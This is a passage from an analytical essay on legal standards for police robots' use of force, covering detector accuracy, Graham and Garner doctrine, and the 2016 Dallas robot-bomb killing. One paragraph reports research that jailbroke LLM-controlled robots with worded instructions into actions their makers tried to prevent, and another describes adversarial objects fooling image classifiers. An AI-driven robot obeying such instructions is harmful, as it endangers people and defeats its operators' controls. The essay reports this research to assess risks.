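These tests only require a model to say what a video shows, which is easier than predicting what will happen next. An older experiment, *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), came closer to testing prediction by giving models matched pictures of a person who might be about to play baseball or commit violence. One model used words such as "gang", "menacing" and "handgun" more often for the Black man, and "crime" and "violence" more often for the white man. These results show a model inventing a threat from very little evidence, but they don't show a simple bias against one group.

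Nobody seems to have compared how well officers and machines predict an attack in the next second or two. Machines have the advantage that they can wait, but no evidence so far shows that they judge intentions better than people do.

### Choosing a response

Dallas records suggest that officers who draw their guns mostly don't fire them. In those records, the best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer was injured. That pattern roughly fits the legal standard, although it doesn't show that each choice was right.

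For machines there is almost nothing to compare this with. There seems to be no published study that gives current AI models shoot-or-don't-shoot scenarios and scores their choices against those of officers or against the law. The nearest studies concern desk work:

- In 2024 Halford and Webster tried ChatGPT on 30 realistic police scenarios about threat and risk, in *Using ChatGPT to evaluate police threats, risk and harm*. The GPT-4 version did much better than its predecessor, but only with a lot of guidance in the prompt.
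- The same year MIT News reported that language models were inconsistent about whether to call the police when they analyzed home surveillance videos.
- Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, put 75 questions about Korean police work to versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Answers from official police manuals averaged 3.88 out of 5, and the models' answers between 2.69 and 3.06. The models did worst on emergency calls.

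Lee and colleagues compared the models with the manuals, not with officers. The models had to answer without looking anything up, and an officer answering from memory might not have scored 3.88 either. The models are also old by now, so the results can't show how current models would do, but they are a reason to test current models before giving them any such task. The form of the test is still unsettled. British police chiefs and the Home Office held a workshop in November 2025 on what an evaluation of language models for policing should contain, according to PROBabLE Futures' *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*.

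An officer operating a machine remotely still decides whether to use force, but under different conditions. Supporters argue that an officer who isn't afraid will choose better, and that a robot can get close enough to use a Taser where an officer couldn't. Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, replies that an operator sees the scene through a camera, without the surrounding sounds and movement, and may misjudge it. Both are probably right some of the time. A simulator could measure fairly cheaply how the two effects balance.

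### Hitting only the target

Police officers often miss. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of rounds fired that strike a suspect. A 2008 RAND study found that between 1998 and 2006, New York officers hit with 18% of their rounds in gunfights and 30% when the suspect did not shoot back. *Hitting (or missing) the mark* (Donner and Popovich, 2019) found that about a third of rounds hit in Dallas shootings from 2003 to 2017 that involved one officer and one suspect.

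These figures are for two cities. PolitiFact found no national numbers readily available when it looked into police marksmanship. A hit rate also doesn't show where the other bullets went. Even the bullets that hit are poorly documented. *The Killing Cascade*, by Nix and colleagues, covers California and Texas, and only California records where on the body bullets strike.

Machines should be better at aiming than at any of the other tasks. A motorized mount doesn't shake or flinch, and a machine can take an extra half-second to aim because it has no life to lose. Armies already buy rifle sights, such as Smart Shooter's SMASH, that track a target and hold back the shot until the barrel lines up with it. But there seems to be no public test of an armed machine in police conditions, with a moving suspect in a hallway and children behind him. The demonstrations of school drones crashing into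 mannequins fall far short of such a test.

The security-camera detector scored 0.94 out of 1 for roughly marking a weapon's location, but 0.70 on a measure that also requires tighter outlines. This is one reason for caution, because a machine that shoots would need the exact location, while an alarm system needs only the rough one.

Better aim would also make mistakes of identification deadlier. An officer who mistakes a phone for a gun and shoots has a fair chance of missing, while a machine that made the same mistake would probably hit. The machine would spare bystanders, but unless it was also better than officers at recognizing phones, it could kill more innocent suspects than they do.

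### From the test to the street

A high test score might not predict performance on the street, because software does best on things that resemble its training pictures. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) tested two general-purpose models on finding objects in images. They found common consumer products about 80% of the time and rare specialized equipment about 30% of the time. Homemade guns are also rare in training pictures.

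A detector's accuracy can also depend on where it is used. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that public collections of weapon images consist mainly of guns and knives in places outside India, so its researchers had to film Indian scenes with blunt weapons themselves. In *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025), models that recognized violence well in one set of videos did worse on a second set. American police couldn't assume that a detector that works in a Florida school would also work on a snowy street in Detroit.

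People may also try to fool the machine. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a computed pattern on its shell. Image software of the time classified it as a rifle from almost every angle, a mistake no officer would make. A criminal would want a gun that the software classifies as something harmless, and a malicious person might put a pattern like the turtle's on somebody else's bag to make it register as a weapon. Officers can be fooled by simpler tricks, such as a real gun painted like a toy.

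Sensors also fail for more ordinary reasons. Rain, mud or a hand can cover a camera's lens, and a flashlight can blind it. Software can detect these problems, but not perfectly. The system in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), designed to detect a covered lens, raised a false alarm in about 22% of the tests with sudden changes in brightness. Without a filter for such changes, the figure was 77%. An unarmed patrol robot could stop when its camera seemed to fail, but a machine protecting someone from a gunman could leave that person in danger if it stopped.

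Robots can be hacked, a danger with no close equivalent among officers. Stanley raised this concern about remotely controlled robots, whose radio links can also fail, as did Isaacs and colleagues. Hackers have another way to attack robots that run on language models. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues used only carefully worded instructions to get robots, including a commercially available robot dog, to do things their makers had tried to prevent.

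### Many copies, one mistake

A detector might have a better overall record than officers and still endanger almost everyone who carries a particular object, because copies of the same detector tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in each of a thousand towns an officer meets a man holding the same unusual black phone case, and that 5% of officers would take it for a gun. About 50 of the men are in danger. If a thousand copies of one detector replaced the officers, hardly any would make the mistake unless the case resembled the guns in the training pictures. In that case nearly all of them would, until somebody noticed the pattern and changed the software.

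Shared errors also make a second opinion worth less. If two independent observers each mistake the case for a gun 5% of the time, both will be wrong about the same man only once in 400 times. If the second observer is a copy of the first and sees the same image, both will be wrong once in 20 times, the same as one observer alone. Buying the second system from a different company helps less than one would hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

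Officers aren't fully independent either. They go through similar training, and in the Milwaukee simulator the type of scene and the suspect's behavior influenced their decisions more than anything else, so officers probably tend to make mistakes in the same situations. But no two officers are identical, and nobody can change all of them overnight. An update to the machines could correct a mistake in every town at once, and a bad update or a successful hack could spread a new mistake just as fast.

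A person would probably give a more useful second opinion on the phone case than another copy of the software, because people and software make different mistakes. But people tend to rely too much on automated advice, as Mustafa and Husain note, so the person would need to look at the picture before hearing that the software had reported a gun.

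## Which parts of the officer's standard exist because officers are human?

Courts excuse many of an officer's mistakes because people judge badly when they are frightened and hurried. The law professor Elizabeth Joh, in *Policing Police Robots* (2016), asked whether a machine should get the same treatment. A machine feels no fear, disgust or anger and can't take offense, so it might be more reliable than a person at deciding in a split second whether to draw a weapon. If so, she asked, should we expect "a narrower set of circumstances" in which a robot's force is reasonable? She left the question open, but it contains the main argument for a stricter standard:

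1. Courts give officers latitude because human judgment is fallible in tense, fast encounters.
2. A machine could judge more reliably in the same encounters.
3. Where the reason for some latitude is missing, the latitude should shrink.
4. So a machine should get less latitude than an officer.

Suppose a man has threatened a cashier with a gun. Police find someone who fits his description standing in a parking lot, a few feet from an attendant. They order him to show his hands, and he reaches into his jacket, perhaps for a gun or a phone. In one version, an officer faces him from fifteen feet away. In another, the officer is in a van around the corner, watching through the camera of a remotely operated robot. In the third, an autonomous machine faces him, and no human decides whether it fires. In all three, the officer or machine can use a gun or a Taser and has to protect the attendant's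 life.

The officer on foot could probably shoot lawfully as soon as the man reaches. Blair's reaction-time experiment suggests that if she waits to see a gun come up, she will fire no sooner than he does. Anyone arguing for a stricter standard for machines has to show why the machine shouldn't be free to shoot at the same moment.

### Fear and plain uncertainty

The first premise is only partly right. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court described police encounters as tense, uncertain and rapidly evolving. Tension and hurry distort human judgment, but uncertainty would affect any observer. An ordinary camera, like an officer, cannot see a phone hidden under a jacket.

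In a passage that Constitutional Law Reporter quotes, the Court compared mistaken force to two other lawful mistakes, arresting the wrong person on probable cause and searching the wrong premises under a valid warrant. Fear has little to do with either. Detectives can calmly plan an arrest for weeks and still arrest the wrong person. The law tolerates such mistakes because police often have to act before they can be certain, and a machine would often have to do the same.

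The rule against hindsight isn't specific to humans either. FLETC's *The "No 20/20 Hindsight" Rule*, a page for police trainees, explains that the rule excludes facts learned later, whether they help or hurt the officer. If Officer Connor had learned the next day that Graham had a violent record, a court could not have counted that in Connor's favor. It would be just as unfair to judge a machine's decision by facts it had no way to obtain.

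The machine would have access to more facts, though. Melanie Reid (2017), in *Rethinking the Fourth Amendment in the Age of Supercomputers*, imagines a robot officer with instant access to enormous databases. It might find the man's name and criminal record before his hand reached his pocket. That might not help him. An old conviction for armed robbery, which an officer on foot might never have known about, would count as one more reason to shoot.

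Joh mentions another purpose of deference. Officers may hesitate and get hurt if courts give them too little, and may kill people needlessly if courts give them too much. Fear of a lawsuit won't make a machine hesitate, but it might lead the people who configure the machine to make it wait too long, which would put the attendant at risk. Some of the deference therefore protects the people police are trying to protect, and that reason for it still applies when a machine replaces the officer.

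The second premise, that machines judge more reliably than officers, is still unproven. A machine that feels no fear can still mistake a phone for a gun, so calmness alone doesn't make its judgment more reliable. For now, the argument is only that a machine should get less latitude if it does judge more reliably.

### What guns did to an old rule

*Tennessee v. Garner* offers some support for the third premise. The common-law rule that let officers kill fleeing felons developed when weapons were what the U.S. Supreme Court called "rudimentary". An officer could kill a suspect almost only in a hand-to-hand struggle, which put the officer in danger too. American police began carrying handguns only in the second half of the nineteenth century, and could then shoot a fleeing suspect from a safe distance. The same rule now permitted a kind of killing that had hardly been possible before. The Court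 concluded that changes in law and technology had distorted the rule "almost beyond recognition", and declined to read it into the Fourth Amendment.

This precedent is useful to anyone who wants courts to reconsider *Graham* for robots, but it doesn't go as far as Joh's question. Technology was only one of the Court's reasons, along with the decline of the death penalty and the stricter rules that many states and police departments had already adopted.

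Guns had also made the old rule deadlier. A machine that judged better than an officer would presumably kill fewer people by mistake under the same rule, so better judgment alone doesn't create the problem the Court was correcting. *Garner* fits the remotely operated robot better, because the robot, like the handgun, lets police kill without coming within reach of the suspect. *Garner* also fits an operator who has had an hour to think. Giving her *Graham*'s allowance for split-second judgments would apply old words to a situation they don't describe.

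### Four ways to be stricter

"Less latitude" could mean at least four things, and people who want a stricter standard for machines don't always say which one they mean.

- With a higher threat threshold, the threat would have to be more probable, more serious or more imminent before the machine could use force. It could shoot when it saw a gun, but not when the man reached.
- With a smaller allowance for mistake, the machine could shoot at the same level of threat as an officer, but a false belief would excuse less. If the man had a phone that a good detector would have recognized, the shooting would be unlawful, even if many officers would have made the same mistake.
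- A duty to use lesser means would require the machine to fire the Taser, or roll between the man and the attendant, if that would work.
- A duty before the encounter would fall on the people who build and deploy the machine. They might have to test it on thousands of people pulling phones out of jackets, or send it in with a shield.

The threshold is separate from the allowance for mistake, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the rule says a machine must be 95% sure it sees a gun, and the machine reports 95%, which meets this high threshold. If its makers tuned it so badly that it is wrong half the time when it reports 95%, the threshold does not give people the protection it should. A court would need a strict rule on mistakes to catch the problem.

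Joh's argument most directly supports giving machines less allowance for mistakes. If the law excuses an officer's error because fear and hurry caused it, that reason does not apply to the same error by a machine that was neither afraid nor short of time.

The argument gives much weaker support to a higher threat threshold. The threshold balances the man's life against the attendant's, and using a machine doesn't change the value of either life. Speed is a better reason for raising it. The officer shoots early because the man might otherwise fire first. A machine that could recognize a gun and fire in a small fraction of a second could wait for the gun to appear with little added risk to the attendant. The operator in the van could not wait as safely, because her reactions are no faster than other people's and the video link may add delay. So if speed justifies a higher threshold, it does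 so only for some autonomous machines, not for remotely operated ones.

A duty to use lesser means depends mostly on what the machine can do. A robot can roll into the line of fire, while few people would require an officer to step into it. Better judgment helps here too. If a machine really had the "superhuman judgment" that the appeals court in *Scott v. Henrich* would not demand of officers, the court's objection to such a duty would largely disappear. (Accident law has a related idea, that people with unusual skill must use it.)

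The duty before the encounter hardly depends on the second premise. Engineers decide how sure an autonomous machine must be before it fires, and they do so over months and away from any threat, so there is no split-second judgment to excuse. Departments also train officers in advance, but an officer still makes her own decision during the encounter. This duty would make sense even for a machine that was no better than an officer, so it has the firmest support on present evidence.

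### Rules that constrain police and rules that empower them

Isaacs and colleagues suggest a method for deciding which police rules should carry over to robots. Some rules constrain police, such as the warrant requirement for home searches and the ban on coercive interrogation. These rules exist because certain practices harm people, and those practices are no less harmful when a robot carries them out. Such rules should therefore generally apply to robots too.

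Other rules empower police. They let officers do things that most people may not do, or shield them from lawsuits afterwards. Society grants these powers partly because it wants police to do certain jobs, and partly because the jobs are dangerous and leave little time to think. Neither reason transfers easily. People may not want robots to do some of those jobs, and a remote operator is out of harm's way. Isaacs and colleagues would ask three questions before extending a rule to robots:

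- Do we want robots to do this job in the first place?
- Is there a reason to give them the same latitude as officers?
- Would the harms that the existing rule addresses also occur with robots?

Isaacs and colleagues borrow an example from Ric Simmons's *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers* (2020). An officer who has stopped someone and reasonably suspects that he is armed may frisk him, patting down his outer clothing for weapons. The power exists to keep the officer safe, so a remotely controlled robot doesn't need it. But police also need reasonable suspicion to stop someone in the first place, and may not hold him for an unreasonable time. Isaacs and colleagues would keep both of these limits for robots, because a baseless or overlong stop is just as bad when a machine makes it.

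Some powers have more than one purpose. When officers arrest someone at home, they may make a quick sweep of the house for anyone dangerous. This protects the officers, but it may also protect other people in the house. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that a robot might keep this power only when officers have reason to believe others are present.

The frisk probably needs a similar exception, because it can protect bystanders and officers who arrive later. Removing the power to frisk could also make the machine more likely to shoot the man in the parking lot. If it had stopped him a minute earlier but could not search him, it would have less evidence about whether he was armed when he reached into his jacket.

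The officer's standard both authorizes force and limits it, so the method requires separating the standard into parts. The table lists each part with the reasons courts and scholars have given for it.

| Part of the officer's standard | Main reason for it | Does the reason apply to a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Force must be reasonable | Unjustified force harms people | Yes |
| Courts ignore hindsight | Nobody can act on facts that are out of reach | Yes, though a machine may have more facts within reach |
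| Police may act without being certain | Waiting for certainty can cost lives | Yes, though a fast machine can sometimes wait longer |
| Courts allow for split-second judgments | Fear and hurry distort human judgment | Only where a human operator really is hurried |
| Several different responses can be lawful | Judges can't expect one perfect answer from every officer | Partly, since copies of a machine can all respond alike |
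| Police need not use the least force | Finding the mildest option would take superhuman judgment | Weakly, if the machine's judgment is that good |

Only the allowance for split-second judgments comes close to being purely human.

Isaacs and colleagues conclude that the standards for robots' use of force must be "far more stringent" than those for officers. They want strong requirements to de-escalate, and suggest that lawmakers might permit robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal. Both ideas are versions of a duty to use lesser means. They also propose that the weapon stay locked until a supervisor has approved the force and certified that it complies with new guidelines, and that an independent body publicly review every use of force.

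The lock would confine robotic force to sieges and other slow encounters. In the parking lot, the man would have fired, or answered his phone, long before a supervisor could certify anything. Limiting robotic force to slow encounters might be sensible, but lawmakers should know that they are choosing this when they adopt the lock.

### Parity and its critics

Supporters of parity, such as Reid, think courts should treat robots identically to their human counterparts. Reid mainly wants people to be able to challenge what a robot does. A defendant could ask a court to exclude evidence that a robot obtained illegally, and a person injured by a robot could bring a Section 1983 claim without a judge dismissing it because the complaint is about a machine. This is a good reason to give people the same remedies against robots as against officers, but it doesn't show that robots should get the same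 latitude to use force. Reid also sets aside the question of whether robots should be armed.

The Volokh Conspiracy legal blog's *Robots Don't Kill People (at Least Not Yet)*, posted while San Francisco was considering its policy, defends holding police to the same standard for remotely operated robots as for other weapons. It argues that a robot is a weapon, like a rifle that can go around corners, and that the person who pushes the button is using it to kill. Police may use it that way when they have good reason to think that someone is about to kill and that killing him is necessary to stop him. The post adds that operators will often have more time than officers usually do to work out whether deadly force is necessary, and that autonomous robots might call for "additional thinking".

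Stanley, at the ACLU, wrote that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a gun, a fist or a remotely controlled robot. Courts will always ask whether the person posed an imminent threat and whether lethal force was "a reasonable last resort".

Both descriptions are stricter than the constitutional rule for officers. Courts generally require only that deadly force fall within the range of what is reasonable, not that it be necessary or a last resort. San Francisco's draft policy was also stricter than that rule, and an earlier draft had ruled out all force by robots, according to the Washington Examiner's *At least the death robots don't have guns*. When people picture a robot killing someone, they seem to assume a duty to use lesser means, even when they say the ordinary rules should apply.

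Isaacs and colleagues accept applying many of the rules that constrain officers equally to robots, partly because this parity would be easy to enact. A legislature could pass a short bill that made police follow the same requirements when they search a home with a robot as when they search it in person. But Isaacs and colleagues warn against treating robots like people without asking why a rule exists. They also think the law regulates human officers too loosely, so parity would copy its weaknesses.

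### Does the present test already adjust?

Opponents of a new rule have a good reply to Joh. The existing test already covers all the circumstances, and *Barnes* removed any time limit on them. In *Graham*, the Court made allowance for split-second judgments because officers are "often" forced to make them. A court can leave that allowance out when nobody was forced to make one. A machine with more time and better information would then face closer scrutiny without a new standard.

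Michael Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, describes how a court might judge force used through a remotely operated robot. The court could compare the robot's sensors and video lag with the best available. It could also ask how much good information the operator had, how well she coordinated with the officer beside the robot, and whether she spoke to the suspect. She can't smell or touch anything at the scene, but a court might decide that sharper sight and hearing make up for that. Sinclair also expects an operator to decide more deliberately because she is in no personal danger, though this advantage may shrink as future headsets more closely imitate being there.

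The reply works well for mistakes about facts. Suppose the operator had watched the man for ten minutes and seen him put a phone in that pocket. If she then shot him for reaching, a court would hold that knowledge against her, just as it would with an officer who had seen the same thing.

Wanebo (2019), in a UCLA Law Review comment on the Dallas killing, treats the robot as an extension of the officer but argues that *Graham* falls short when an officer has time to consider her options, as anyone using a remotely controlled vehicle "undoubtedly does". That claim is too strong. The operator in the van has no more time than the officer on foot, because the man could shoot the attendant just as quickly in either case. But Wanebo's point fits Dallas, where police detonated the robot's explosives more than two hours after the gun battle. An officer with that much time can consider many alternatives,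 but the present test doesn't require her to choose the mildest one that would work.

The range of conduct the law permits causes a similar difficulty for the autonomous machine. Courts ask whether a reasonable officer could have used the force. A reasonable officer could shoot when the man reaches, so the machine could too, even though it might safely have waited to see what he pulled out. To reach a different result, a court would have to ask what a reasonable machine with those reactions would have done. Perhaps it should, but no human officer could meet that test, so the court would be applying a stricter standard even if it still called the standard reasonableness.

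The range of responses that the law allows is even riskier when the machines are identical copies. Among a thousand officers who face a man reaching into his jacket, some will shoot and some will hold back, and the law accepts both. The maker of a thousand identical machines picks one response for all of them. If it picked the most forceful response that the law allows, each shooting might be lawful, but there would be far more shootings than among the officers.

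More time and information also do little to create a duty to use less forceful means. Suppose the man does pull out a gun, and the machine identifies it correctly and could either shoot him or roll between him and the attendant. A court may count the failure to block him against the police, but shooting an armed man who is about to fire is normally well within the range of reasonable force. The present test is also poorly suited to imposing duties before the encounter. *Barnes* left open whether officers answer for danger they created themselves, and the engineer who set the machine's threshold was not an officer on the scene.

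Even where the test could adjust, it might do so slowly. Isaacs and colleagues point out that qualified immunity could block many claims, because each new robot or feature could present facts that no court has considered. Court rulings might take years to provide much guidance. Joh, quoting other scholars, calls the officer's test "notoriously opaque and fact-dependent". Officers can work with such a test to some extent because they use their own judgment at the scene, but an engineer has to choose a setting before the machine leaves the factory.

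Sinclair thinks the present test can handle human operators, and autonomous machines that carry only less-lethal weapons and work beside an officer. He argues that the test doesn't require perfection, so it can allow some unpredictable behavior if that behavior is unlikely to be unlawful. But he wouldn't use it for deadly force by autonomous machines. Under the existing cases, a court might uphold a machine's decision to kill a fleeing felon if the machine had identified him, his crime was serious enough and he had ignored an order to stop. Sinclair considers this too permissive. He would instead ask whether the benefit to society of letting machines use deadly force outweighs the risk, and he expects the answer to be no until the technology matures and the public accepts it.

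One of his suggestions for autonomous machines with less-lethal weapons is to program a bias toward inaction, so that the machine does nothing unless the situation strictly meets every criterion for force. If the criteria included a visible weapon, the machine in the parking lot could not even fire its Taser when the man reached into his jacket, although the officer on foot could probably have fired her gun.

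## Can force be justified when no officer is in danger?

An officer who shoots the man in the parking lot can say that he might have shot her first. Police who send a machine instead lose most of that justification because he can't shoot an officer who isn't there, so they have to show that he endangered somebody else. American police first killed a person with a robot in Dallas in July 2016, and it isn't obvious who was in immediate danger when they did.

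### The killing of Micah Johnson

On the evening of July 7, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling and Philando Castile. Shortly before 9 p.m. Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran, parked near a community college on the route and began shooting at police with a rifle. He killed five officers and wounded nine more, along with two civilians. A police bullet hit him, but he shot his way into the college. About fifteen minutes after the first shots, officers had cornered him on the second floor. Thomas Wanebo's *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (2018) gives the fullest legal account.

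Johnson was in an alcove behind a brick corner, and officers covered both ways out. To reach him, they would have had to cross thirty feet of open hallway on one side or come through a door within a few feet of his rifle on the other.

Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked with Johnson for four hours from about 30 feet away, moving around so that Johnson couldn't aim at his voice. Johnson said he was furious about white officers killing Black men. He taunted the police and told them he had planted bombs downtown. Police chief David Brown thought he seemed delusional, but Gordon found him "very lucid, very sane, very determined", as he recalled ten years later in Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*. Gordon offered to let Johnson tell his story to television crews, but Johnson answered that he had said enough with his rifle.

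Meanwhile the SWAT team, which handles sieges, was looking for a way to end this one. Jamie Thompson's *Standoff* (2020) follows Jeremy Borchardt, the officer who proposed the bomb. The team rejected tear gas because many officers had come without masks and Johnson would probably come out shooting. They ruled out firing heavy rifles through the wall because they didn't know exactly where he was and weren't sure all the students and teachers had left. They had a robot that could hold a shotgun, but it was so slow that Johnson might disable it before it fired. Borchardt then suggested sending a robot to the corner with a pound of explosive.

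His sergeant, Josh Hertel, refused at first. The team normally used a few grams of explosive, and a pound might injure the officers in such a confined space. If they pulled back and the bomb failed, Johnson could escape. Borchardt replied that they already had authority to use deadly force and that their orders let them use any weapon available, just as an officer who lost his pistol in a gunfight could pick up a rock. Hertel then agreed.

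Brown heard the plan at about 12:45 a.m. and approved it on the way to see the families of the dead officers. His only guidance about the explosive was "Don't bring the building down", according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*. Gordon kept Johnson talking while officers drove the robot into position, down the hallway and around the corner. Johnson shot at it without effect. Just before 1:30 a.m., officers detonated the charge and killed him.

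People devised, built and approved the bomb, steered the robot and detonated it. *Policing Police Robots* also stresses that the robot was remotely controlled. The Dallas case therefore shows how people may act when a machine lets them kill from behind cover, but it offers no evidence about how well machines judge threats.

Brown said afterwards that the decision "wasn't an ethical dilemma for me" (ABC7, *Dallas PD chief defends decision to kill suspect in deadly ambush*). In January 2018 prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. The prosecutor pointed out that all police shootings there must go to a grand jury, so sending the case to one didn't imply that prosecutors suspected a crime (CBS News, *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*). The grand jury's decision didn't settle whether the killing was constitutional. At that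 point the authorities were still withholding the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations, KERA News (2018) reported.

### Who was in danger at 1:30 a.m.?

Two of the three *Graham* factors are easy to apply. Johnson had committed mass murder, and he resisted arrest by shooting at police several times during the standoff. The remaining factor is whether he was an immediate threat.

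Brown said that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. That explains why nobody stormed the alcove, but not why police had to kill Johnson that night, because they could also have stayed where they were. If officers are in danger only when they attack, the danger is a good reason to attack with a robot, but they still need another reason to attack at all.

It is uncertain how safe the officers were behind cover. Wanebo notes that Johnson didn't hit any officers during four hours in that hallway, which suggests that their positions were fairly good. Borchardt was less confident at the start. Bullets had already gone through the Sheetrock, and he thought one would eventually hit somebody. The team then moved back behind concrete-block walls, put up Kevlar panels and left a robot with a camera in the hallway, to gain a second or two of warning if Johnson came out. He might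 well have done so, since earlier that night he had charged an officer sheltering behind a pillar and shot him in the back of the head.

A court would very probably have upheld the killing under *Graham*. Johnson had just murdered five people, had said he wanted to kill more, and was still shooting from time to time. Even if waiting would have worked, the officers had no duty to choose the least forceful means.

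### Wanebo's "Dallas test"

Wanebo thinks the present law makes such cases too easy for the police. A police sniper who fires late in an unchanging siege can get the same latitude as an officer whose suspect suddenly draws a gun. Wanebo would keep the *Graham* factors and have courts consider four more:

- How long did the officers have to decide? Wanebo puts this first. If they had time only to see the threat and react, the ordinary *Graham* analysis applies. If they had time to think, the court should defer to them less.
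- Did they have a nonlethal alternative, and did they consider it? It must be available, practical and viable. A Taser that reaches 35 feet isn't practical against someone farther away, and tear gas isn't viable against a man in a gas mask.
- Was the scene static or changing? A car chase can last for hours without giving the officers in it a moment to plan, so a long incident doesn't always mean a considered decision.
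- Was the person actually an imminent threat, or only in a position to become one? Wanebo's example is Laquan McDonald, a teenager who was walking away from Chicago police with a small knife when an officer shot him sixteen times. McDonald could have attacked someone, but he was not attacking or preparing to attack anyone.

No single factor decides the case, and Wanebo admits that the result would still depend partly on a judge's gut feeling. The benefit is that the judge would have to discuss the alternatives that police passed over.

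The test amounts to a duty to use lesser means and a higher threat threshold. It depends on how much time is available, not on whether a machine is used, so it would apply to the sniper but have little effect on the hurried operator in the van.

### A strict test with a lenient result

Wanebo writes that he at first felt the killing was a summary execution in revenge for the dead officers, but that working through his own test changed his mind.

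The first and third factors called for close scrutiny, since police had four hours and the situation barely changed. But Wanebo sided with the police on alternatives. An officer with a Taser would have had to step into Johnson's line of fire, and Johnson's body armor might have stopped the probes. A flashbang, a grenade that stuns people with light and noise, would have helped only if officers had then rushed him. A robot could have delivered tear gas, but the gas might have provoked Johnson to charge and hidden him as he did. Police had tried to negotiate and failed. They could have waited, but Wanebo thought this would have let Johnson choose when to make a final attack.

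The fourth factor nearly weighed against the use of force. Wanebo writes that if the danger had been confined to the hallway, Johnson would not have been an imminent threat when he died. But Johnson had claimed there were bombs, and a reasonable officer could have believed that he might set one off at any moment by dialing a phone. The claims turned out to be false, but that was known only afterward. Wanebo still calls the killing reckless because, if the bombs were real, police had killed the one person who could say where they were, and had set off a pound of explosive next to a man who might have been carrying more.

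The bomb threats are a weak basis for that result. Brown's main stated worry was that Johnson would charge and kill more officers, and in Thompson's account of the planning, the SWAT officers worry about gunfire and escape. A court could still count the bomb threats, because under *Graham* courts disregard officers' motives and consider whether the known facts justified the force. But the plan was poorly suited to that danger. Johnson saw the robot coming and had time to shoot at it, so he would also have had time to set off a bomb by phone.

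Wanebo also dismisses waiting too quickly. Three months later, a man in Palm Springs, California, shot three officers, killing two, then barricaded himself in his home and traded fire with a SWAT team. Police captured him alive after twelve hours. Wanebo mentions this case, but only to show that a terrible crime doesn't by itself justify killing the suspect. Johnson was also bleeding and might have passed out if police had waited. But Gordon, who had listened to Johnson for four hours, still believes that he came to die and would have killed more people. Gordon is probably the best witness on that point, although he also took part in the operation.

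Borchardt's argument that officers may use any weapon once they may use deadly force also needs a limit. As Stanley points out, force can be unconstitutional because the weapon is likely to harm bystanders. Two students were hiding in the college that night, and police didn't bring them out until the next morning. The team had rejected rifle fire through the walls partly because bystanders might still be inside. That risk should also have counted against using a pound of explosive, though the bomb did go off close to its target.

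So the killing was probably lawful under *Graham*, but it is more doubtful under Wanebo's test than he acknowledges. The case also doesn't help much in choosing between standards, because nearly all of them would permit killing a man who had just murdered five people. The law professor Ryan Calo said at the time that the moment to get nervous would be when police use of robots became routine. Scherer (2016) quotes him and agrees in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*.

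### When someone shoots only at the robot

Police may use deadly force to defend themselves or other people. The question of whether they may use it to defend a machine didn't arise in Dallas, because police had already sent the bomb when Johnson shot at the robot.

Suppose the parking lot is empty except for the man and an armed robot, and the nearest officer is three blocks away. The man pulls out a gun and starts shooting at the robot. May the robot or its operator shoot back?

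Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says no. His essay on the Fourth Amendment treats it as a safeguard against authoritarian government as well as a protection of privacy. In a summary of the argument, *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), he writes that police robots are property, at least for now, and should never use deadly force to defend themselves. (He also worries that machines would obey orders that soldiers or officers might refuse.)

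Scherer reaches the same conclusion from parity. He thinks a department's policy on lethal force should be identical whether an officer uses it in person or remotely. Most such policies allow lethal force only when officers reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury to an officer or a member of the public. A robot is neither, so these policies, read literally, forbid killing a person to save a robot. The standard in *Garner* also refers to a threat to the officer or to others. A person can therefore favor parity and still deny that robots have a right of self-defense.

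A police lawyer might object that the man has shown he is armed and willing to fire at the police. That matters if he then runs toward a crowded street, because *Garner* allows officers to shoot some dangerous suspects to prevent their escape. But the justification would be the danger to people on the street, and the shots at the robot would only be evidence of that danger. They would be weaker evidence than shots at an officer, since someone willing to wreck a machine may not be willing to kill.

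Protecting the robot sometimes protects people. Suppose the robot has rolled between the man and the parking attendant, and he is shooting it to get at her. Her life then depends on the robot, so the operator may shoot to defend her.

The robot's own weapon could be another danger. During the siege at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, in 1992, federal agents sent out a remote-controlled vehicle with a shotgun strapped to it, and members of the besieged family took the shotgun off, according to Wanebo. If the man in the parking lot tried the same thing, police could argue that they had to shoot him to keep him from getting a second gun. But they would have brought that gun themselves, and *Barnes* left open how much this kind of police-created danger counts. Police could avoid most of the problem by sending an unarmed robot or by fitting a weapon that nobody else can fire.

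Tokson and supporters of parity disagree more about less-lethal force. Officers may use moderate force to arrest a person who is damaging police property and resisting, even if nobody is in danger, so parity would probably let a robot use a Taser in that situation. Tokson would sharply limit less-lethal force by robots, because the pain, fear, confusion and stress that help justify an officer's force don't affect a machine. But those reactions are only part of why the law allows force. The law lets an officer tackle a fleeing burglar because somebody has to make the arrest, whether or not the officer is frightened or in pain. A robot that could never use force to make an arrest could follow and film people but could not arrest anyone who refused to cooperate.

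That might be acceptable in the empty parking lot, where officers could arrest the man later. The Dallas robot cost $151,000, a small sum compared with a life. In a siege, however, a gunman might destroy one robot after another until officers had to go in themselves. A ban on using any force to protect robots could therefore put officers back in danger. That is an argument for letting a robot use a Taser or pepper spray in such cases, but not for killing someone to save the equipment.

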